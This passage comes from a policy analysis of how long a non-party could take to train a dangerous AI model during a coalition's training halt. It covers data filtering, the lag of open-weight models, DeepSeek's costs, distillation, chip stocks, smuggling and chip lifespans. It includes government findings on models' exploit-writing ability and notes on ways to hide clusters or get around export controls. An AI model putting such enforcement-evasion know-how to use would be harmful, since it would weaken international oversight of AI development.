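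Careful selection of data also helps small developers most. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did much better with filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with the unfiltered text, because they could learn from poor pages without being made worse by them. For a public collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP. This estimate is another long extrapolation, but it is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs they cite. Every outsider is far below that level and should gain from filtering.

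This is worse news for a coalition than the experiments on Transformers, because an outsider can copy data and doesn't need a large cluster to benefit from it. Anyone can download the collections that Patel and Han used. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. An outsider that has been using poor data could make several years of progress in the time it takes to download better data.

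Private data are harder to get. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. A non-party would have to commission similar data, steal existing data, or recover some of its value through distillation. If the coalition halted training, its companies would also have much less reason to keep buying such data. Gains from public data are limited too, because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by filtering it again.

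### What the explanations mean for the deadline

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that a cap on training runs would hold for longer than people think. Using an earlier version of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it calculates that the compute requirement halved about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with every seven months when compute was growing. Most of that slower progress came from one change, the switch to Transformers. If compute stopped growing, developers would no longer get increasing returns from old inventions and would have to find new ones.

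This is a good reason to distrust rates that come from comparing recent models with LSTMs, but a weaker reason to lower estimates of g that come from recent models. GPT-4 was a Transformer, and so were the later models that matched its score with less and less compute. Researchers had also corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text before GPT-4 came out. So neither of these two big changes can explain why the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell more than eightfold a year between 2023 and 2025. The remaining possible causes are better data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, post-training and GPT-4's own inefficiency, and an outsider can take advantage of all of them. Epoch AI also thinks better data is a more likely explanation for recent progress, because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

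A new invention that works best at large scale could also help an outsider more than the outsider's small compute budget suggests. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP and the outsider can manage 10^24. A new method then cuts the compute needed for training runs as large as 10^27 FLOP by a factor of 100, but saves much less on small ones. The outsider's current models would improve only moderately, but the dangerous model would now require 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 times what the outsider can manage instead of 1,000 times. The method's dependence on scale would help the coalition only afterwards, because further inventions of the same kind would save less as the requirement fell.

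### Inventing a method with few chips

An outsider that can't copy new methods would have to invent its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many chips that takes. It lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimates from the original papers how much compute the experiments behind each one used and how powerful the hardware was.

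Half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. The share would also have been half under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a model. Testing some of them still took many chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically.

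This is compatible with the finding that the largest gains depend on scale, because a method can take little compute to discover even if its full benefit needs a large cluster. The Transformer is an example. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s could repeat in three and a half hours. The Transformer's advantage was already clear at that size, and it kept growing as companies built larger models.

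Other methods are harder to recognise as useful. An outsider testing sparse attention on a model with 50 million parameters would have seen it double the compute needed and might well have dropped it. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing in larger models, so they understate the compute a research programme uses. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully.

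Josephson (2025) summarizes the work by Sanderson and colleagues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and concludes that access to large clusters gives a real advantage in research. Tom Davidson objected that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though only a few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That answers Davidson's point about companies, but it gives a coalition only limited reassurance, because a determined state could obtain a few hundred H100s.

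However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A non-party with 290 H100s would then struggle to run the typical experiment and train a large model in the same year. It could still use others' discoveries, since it could learn from published results which methods work at scale without repeating the failed experiments.

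### An experiment large enough to settle it

The best first experiment would repeat Patel and Han's with far more compute. It would need several generations of recipes and data, each tried at budgets from 10^19 to at least 10^22 FLOP. A hundred runs at 10^22 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a month, which a large company or a government could easily afford. The researchers would have to tune every recipe at every size, or the old ones would look worse than they are. They would also need tests closer to the capabilities a coalition worries about than easy multiple-choice questions are.

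If new methods and data saved the same factor at every budget, a coalition could use a single g in the formula for T. If the savings grew with compute, each improvement would help an outsider less as the compute requirement fell toward its budget, so T would be longer than a constant g implies. If the savings were largest at small budgets, as the work on filtering suggests for data, T would be shorter. Runs of 10^22 FLOP would still be a hundred times smaller than what an outsider with 290 H100s could manage, but they would require far less extrapolation than runs of 10^17.

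## How far followers trail the leading models

Experiments help explain why training gets cheaper, but they cannot show how quickly followers catch up. Comparing released models does show this, and it doesn't require guessing how much compute went into them. The usual comparison is between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. The best closed models are American, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Most estimates from 2026 put the open-weight models two to eight months behind.

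### From test scores to months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to look up when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December, using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

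When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model appeared. A lag measured at release is therefore the smallest it will be for that model. Several other leading open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo in December 2026) behind at release.

Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated its capability index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. That is a low bar, and requiring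 a higher central score would raise the average to six months.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag using METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Mozilla's fit to these data puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, describes the fit as simplified.

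The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of two government bodies that run their own tests, gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. The institute also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months. It treats the network results as the weaker evidence because there are few networks.

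The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed models and tasks on one scale of ability and difficulty, much like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It used 16 sets of tasks and 35 models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

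### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed to be only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and developers cannot train for the ones that are private. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public mathematics test. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

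Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had equally mixed results in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put it about a month and a half behind the leading models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Short programming problems and tasks that require a series of actions make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and Kimi K3 was unusually good at programming. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to tests that separate strong models from weak ones. Its figure for Kimi K3 was preliminary, but most other estimates of the general lag are closer to five months than to one and a half.

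A model's lag in general ability can understate its lag in a dangerous skill. In July the two government bodies jointly tested Kimi K3 on writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

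The American models had recently made an unusual jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of writing exploits, into a single index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. UK AISI had warned that its own estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag could not be used to predict whether followers would match this jump. But by October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on the same index, so the jump had not made the lag much longer.

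A model half a year behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The UK institute's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months on its hacking tests, compared with 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI's estimates of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The lags at release in Raschka's list show no clear trend: 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026 and 64 in November.

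In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Such forecasts are fragile. In scaling01's analysis, for example, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but never on Epoch AI's.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles, opening when a leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason, and closing as others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of an era halved with each new era. Three eras give only two such halvings. By the time followers match that first model, the leader has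 usually released a better one, so the lag behind the leader's current model may not have halved.

The evidence suggests that the lag has stayed at several months since 2024, shrinking just after a strong open-weight release and growing after a leader's breakthrough. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that the model is at least four months behind, with a central guess of six, and adds that models now improve more each month than they used to.

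### Models the public cannot use

Most of these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 and did not offer it to the public. Mythos Preview was, by scaling01's estimate, slightly more capable than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by 4 November.

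That is five months after Fable 5 became available, seven months after Mythos Preview did, and more than eight months after Anthropic's own staff began using Mythos Preview, perhaps in an earlier version, on 24 February. These lags are approximate because the comparison mixes two indices. Followers also finish their models before releasing them, which offsets part of the difference. But American companies test for longer before release, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the true lag.

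### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a follower catching up while using restricted chips. US export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H100, so DeepSeek used the H800, a version made for the Chinese market. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

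6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This took 55 days on 2,048 H800s. At $2 an hour per chip, Epoch AI (2025) puts the cost at about $5.3 million.

Epoch AI found DeepSeek's cost figures plausible, despite some commentators' suspicion that they were understated. If anything, it found them high, because the chips ran at only about 23% of their rated speed. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its sub-networks over many chips, so almost every token has to travel between chips several times, and slow connections add to the delay. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data were moving, and arranged the training so that a token tended to use sub-networks on chips close to each other.

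In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by using trial and error to teach V3 to reason, mostly on questions in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that the main part of this training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what V3 had needed, and that all of it cost around $1 million. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000 and said it had used 512 H800 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*.

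DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, though o1 did better on six of the eleven tests that DeepSeek reported for both. R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model at its level, by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

DeepSeek's success was less of a break with the trend than it seemed at the time. Its V3 model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that GPT-4o was already seven months old. Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies in the efficiency of its methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a company that starts six months later needs only about a third as much, even if it makes no improvements of its own.

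The published costs also cover only the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used most of their research compute for other work, such as experiments. A company with just enough chips for one run of V3's size would probably not have known how to carry it out. DeepSeek had far more chips than that, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the delay before export controls took full effect. So the case shows what a skilled company can do with somewhat worse chips, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that can hardly buy any.

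### How distillation works

A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's models. Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probability that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. A company that pays for access to a rival's closed model usually gets only the finished text, so it trains on that instead.

The company first collects many questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out bad answers, often with a program that checks the result. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in ordinary training. The student learns the teacher's way of working through a problem as well as its conclusions. A weak model learning only by trial and error might fail a hard problem hundreds of times before it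 produced anything worth reinforcing. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

DeepSeek did this with its own model, using about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. By the usual rule, one pass through that text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could complete that pass in a day and a half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on difficult competition mathematics (AIME), easier competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

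| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's skill at the easier mathematics. It did little better than guessing on the science questions, which have four options each. Distillation might therefore put a narrow dangerous capability into a very small model, but a dangerous capability that depends on wide knowledge would be harder to transfer.

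### How much followers owe to it

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Ho considers three ways for such companies to get more from each chip: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models.

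Ho doubts that developing new methods favours followers, because leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. Followers certainly copy leaders. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after it appeared. But leaders copy followers too, and a follower that learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months for a training run.

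Distillation helps followers more than it helps leaders. Ho guesses that it lets followers reach nearly the same broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. The open-weight model Olmo 3 outperformed its closest rivals after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers had also made other improvements. Ho adds that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, and that companies still have to do a lot of their own trial-and-error training to get a strong reasoning model.

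It is harder to say how much distillation Chinese companies have done. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these amount to perhaps 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models. That would be enough to improve a model noticeably.

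Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but they have not proved it. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been available for only about three weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so Z.ai would have had to distill it quickly.

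The simple model of a follower's lag gives a rough estimate of how much distillation could shorten it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and budgets grow fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about seven months. If distillation cut that tenfold disadvantage to threefold, the lag would be less than four months. Most measured lags fall between or close to these two figures. This is consistent with Ho's guess, but a slightly different efficiency gain would also fit the measured lags, and some estimates of that gain already include distillation.

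### What these lags say about a non-party

The measured lags are most informative about a pause by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months during such a pause, and the lags agree well with that estimate. If China joined the coalition, however, most of the followers in these comparisons would become parties to the agreement, and the relevant lag would be that of everyone else.

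There is far less evidence on how far developers outside the United States and China trail. In Epoch AI's data, the French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored slightly below the first version of GPT-4, which was 13 months older. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and one old model from a capable company is weak evidence about states with hardly any AI industry. Still, the comparison suggests a longer lag than China's. Scher and colleagues' guess that the next actor trails by a couple of years remains untested.

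Today's followers also have far more compute than many outsiders would. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An outsider with 290 H100s would need about nineteen months for that one run, leaving no time for experiments. But Amazon has enormous numbers of chips, and its Ergo model was still almost six months behind at release, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also reflects skill and how much a company cares about having the best model, and a determined government might care a great deal.

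A coalition could lengthen the lag by taking away some of what has kept followers close. If its companies stopped publishing their methods, outsiders would have to rediscover them. If the companies also stopped selling access to their newest models, outsiders could not train on those models' answers. Outsiders would still know that the capability was possible, which would help them decide what to try. Academics imitated AlphaFold 2 from little more than an outline of its design, though their version's average accuracy score was about 80, compared with 90 for the original.

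Models that are already public would remain available. An outsider could use them as teachers or train them further, and get close to the level of the best open-weight model for a tiny fraction of its development cost. Beyond that level, it would have no teacher and would need its own large training runs, experiments, and trial and error. How long an outsider would take to build a dangerous model therefore depends partly on how capable the last public model was when the coalition closed off access. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one.

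## How many AI chips lie outside a coalition, and how long they last

An outsider with no stronger model to copy has to rely on its own chips. In the formula for T, these chips determine K0, the largest training run it could carry out at signing, and h, the factor by which that maximum size changes each year. Records of chip sales and trade give a fair estimate of K0. The evidence on h is weaker, because h depends on how long chips last and how many an outsider can still get.

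### The world's stock

Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. (Eight-bit operations use short, imprecise numbers, which are now common in training.) Most of the underlying sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

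*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the total at 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 and 21.3 million in late 2025, or growth of about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found that yearly growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

No firm figure exists yet for the world's total AI compute at the end of 2026. Companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, nearly two thirds of them from Nvidia, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If shipments have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total will pass 50 million around the end of December. As a rough check, Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that about 60 of the largest sites, some still under construction, came to 12 million H100-equivalents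 in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% elsewhere, or some nine million H100-equivalents if the total is 50 million. Many of those chips are in countries that would probably join a coalition led by the United States and China, and some belong to American companies. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and others found that companies had about 80% of the computing power, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*.

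The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on China's large clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. A member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave China a much larger share, 21% to the United States' 46%, in Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. But that was a share of all computing capacity, which includes more than AI chips.

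### Small shares and large training runs

Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Weekly*. Their holdings rose almost fivefold, but their share of Cuofano's totals fell from about 10% to 5%.

Even a stock of older chips can do a lot of training. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, has a rated speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, a bit under a third of an H100's. At 40% utilization (the fraction of its rated speed that a chip sustains), 10,000 of them running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) could perform

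10,000 × (3.1 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is almost exactly what DeepSeek used to train V3. The table repeats the calculation for other stocks of chips. The last column uses the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, which is xAI's Grok 4.

| Chips | FLOP in 30 days | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A100s | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | 129 years |
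| 10,000 A100s | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3 months | 13 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 month | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3 days | 5 months |

Suppose a coalition controls 99% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 1% is 500,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run every month. Even if the coalition controlled 99.99%, the remaining 5,000 could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, more than DeepSeek-R1 took to train.

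These are upper limits on what outsiders could do. The chips would probably belong to many companies in several countries, and a government would have to gather them and connect them well. Utilization of 40% is also optimistic for old chips with slow connections. DeepSeek's skilled engineers reached only about 23% on their H800s, and at that utilization the durations in the table would be 1.7 times as long.

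A cluster of this size might also be hard to find. Some rough figures come from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by MIRI staff arguing for a halt. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker, probably has enough diesel generators to power about 10,000 of the most advanced chips. The generators would burn about one tanker truck of fuel a day. The page describes such deliveries as noticeable, but they would be far less conspicuous than the power lines to a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers may also become able to spread one training run over many sites, which would weaken any limit on the size of a single cluster.

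### Resale, rental and smuggling

Chips often end up somewhere other than where their first buyer installed them, most simply through resale. The world's AI chips in early 2024 totaled about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, little more than half of what companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone, so owners can replace those older chips without losing much capacity. But if 1% of them went to a non-party, it would have 25,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do a 10^25 FLOP run in less than two weeks. Sales figures are little help in tracking resale because they count a chip only when the seller first delivers it.

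Legal exports have added to the stock outside the United States and its allies. Nvidia and AMD designed chips such as the H800, H20 and MI308X to comply with American limits on sales to China. Companies could also ship better chips to Southeast Asia with fewer restrictions until 19 November 2026, when a new American rule took effect. It requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass them on, but exempts many American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule does not recall chips already shipped.

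It also covers data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. In October, before the rule, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported an estimate that China would have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents abroad this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips should matter less to a coalition than chips inside a non-party's borders, because a host country that joins the agreement can cut off the customer the same day. K0 should therefore include only rented chips in countries that stay outside the agreement.

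Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI estimates, partly from American indictments and press reports, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. That median is somewhat higher than those of two other research groups but well within their ranges.

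Trade records suggest that the quantities are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), finds a similar mismatch for Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, because Taiwan records where a shipment is going and China records where the goods were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

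Some of these are ordinary servers, which nobody restricts. But shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per server, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They put the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips.

SemiAnalysis reports, based on its own data, much of it private, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. If the figure covers whole data centres, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the number of H100-equivalents could be higher.

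China is unusual because it can hide shipments in its huge electronics trade and its companies can pay almost any price. A smaller non-party would probably get far fewer chips, particularly if China had joined the coalition and was enforcing the controls. But a smaller state would also need far fewer. One per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about six weeks.

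### How long chips last

MIRI argues that the coalition's position improves over time once it has cut off the supply of chips. Chips break down with use and become obsolete with age, so a non-party's stock should gradually shrink (h below 1).

AI chips surely do break down over time, but it is hard to say how fast. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, though it calls the exact figures controversial and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. There is little public evidence on failure rates alone, and a chip's lifespan probably reflects more than failures. A cloud company may retire a working chip because a new one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. A state that can't buy new chips has no reason to do that, so its chips may well stay in use for more than six years.

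Obsolescence matters much less here than MIRI suggests. A working A100 performs as many operations a second as it did in 2020. It is obsolete compared with newer chips, which matters in a commercial or military race but not if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability.

The table shows how chip failures change T for an outsider that has a thousandth of the compute it needs and gets no new chips, if the same fraction of the remaining chips fails each year. An average life of L years then gives h = e^(−1/L), which is 0.72 for three years and 0.85 for six.

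| Average life of a chip | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 51 years | 9.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 6 years | 23 years | 7.4 years | 3.2 years |
| No failures | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

If methods improve slowly, MIRI's argument is strong. At g = 1.6 and a three-year chip life, the outsider would never train the model, because its last chip would fail decades before the 51 years were up. At g = 3, chip failures give the coalition one to three extra years. At g = 10, Epoch AI's best guess, they give it three to six extra months.

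The timing of chip failures could matter as much as the average lifespan. If every chip worked perfectly for exactly six years and then failed, the outsider at g = 3 would lose its last chips just before it had enough compute. At g = 10, any chips it had bought in the three years before signing would still be running when it needed them. Real failures are probably more spread out, and technicians can repair some servers with parts from others.

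A small, steady supply of new chips would also cancel the effect. To keep 10,000 chips running with an average life of three to six years, an outsider has to replace 1,700 to 3,300 a year. That is at most half a per cent of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. A coalition that wants h below 1 would therefore have to enforce its controls much better than the United States has so far.

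MIRI acknowledges that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take a state with few chips "many years of research". A state that has to invent everything itself may need that long, but one that can copy published methods could do it in three years.

### The supply chain and China's own chips

The supply of new AI chips depends on very few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. To print the smallest features, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which weigh 200 tons, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and come only from the Dutch company ASML.

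The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market. Without enough of this memory, a chipmaker can't turn more processors into finished accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how even the existing suppliers are under strain.

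*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that copying the whole chip supply chain would take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have taken decades to mature. An outsider would not need the best chips, since 10,000 A100s already make a serious cluster. But very few countries have factories that could make even an A100, so a coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would leave most outsiders unable to make their own.

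China is the only likely outsider with a substantial AI chip industry, and it is still far behind. Huawei, its biggest AI chip developer, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

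Satellite images lead to a similar conclusion. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. The site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

These comparisons are more reassuring to an American company that wants to stay ahead than to a coalition that wants to prevent a particular model. On paper, the chips Huawei shipped in that one quarter could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run every two or three days. If China stayed outside the agreement, its stock would keep growing even without imports, and MIRI's argument about breakdown would not apply.

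### How many models will pass a threshold

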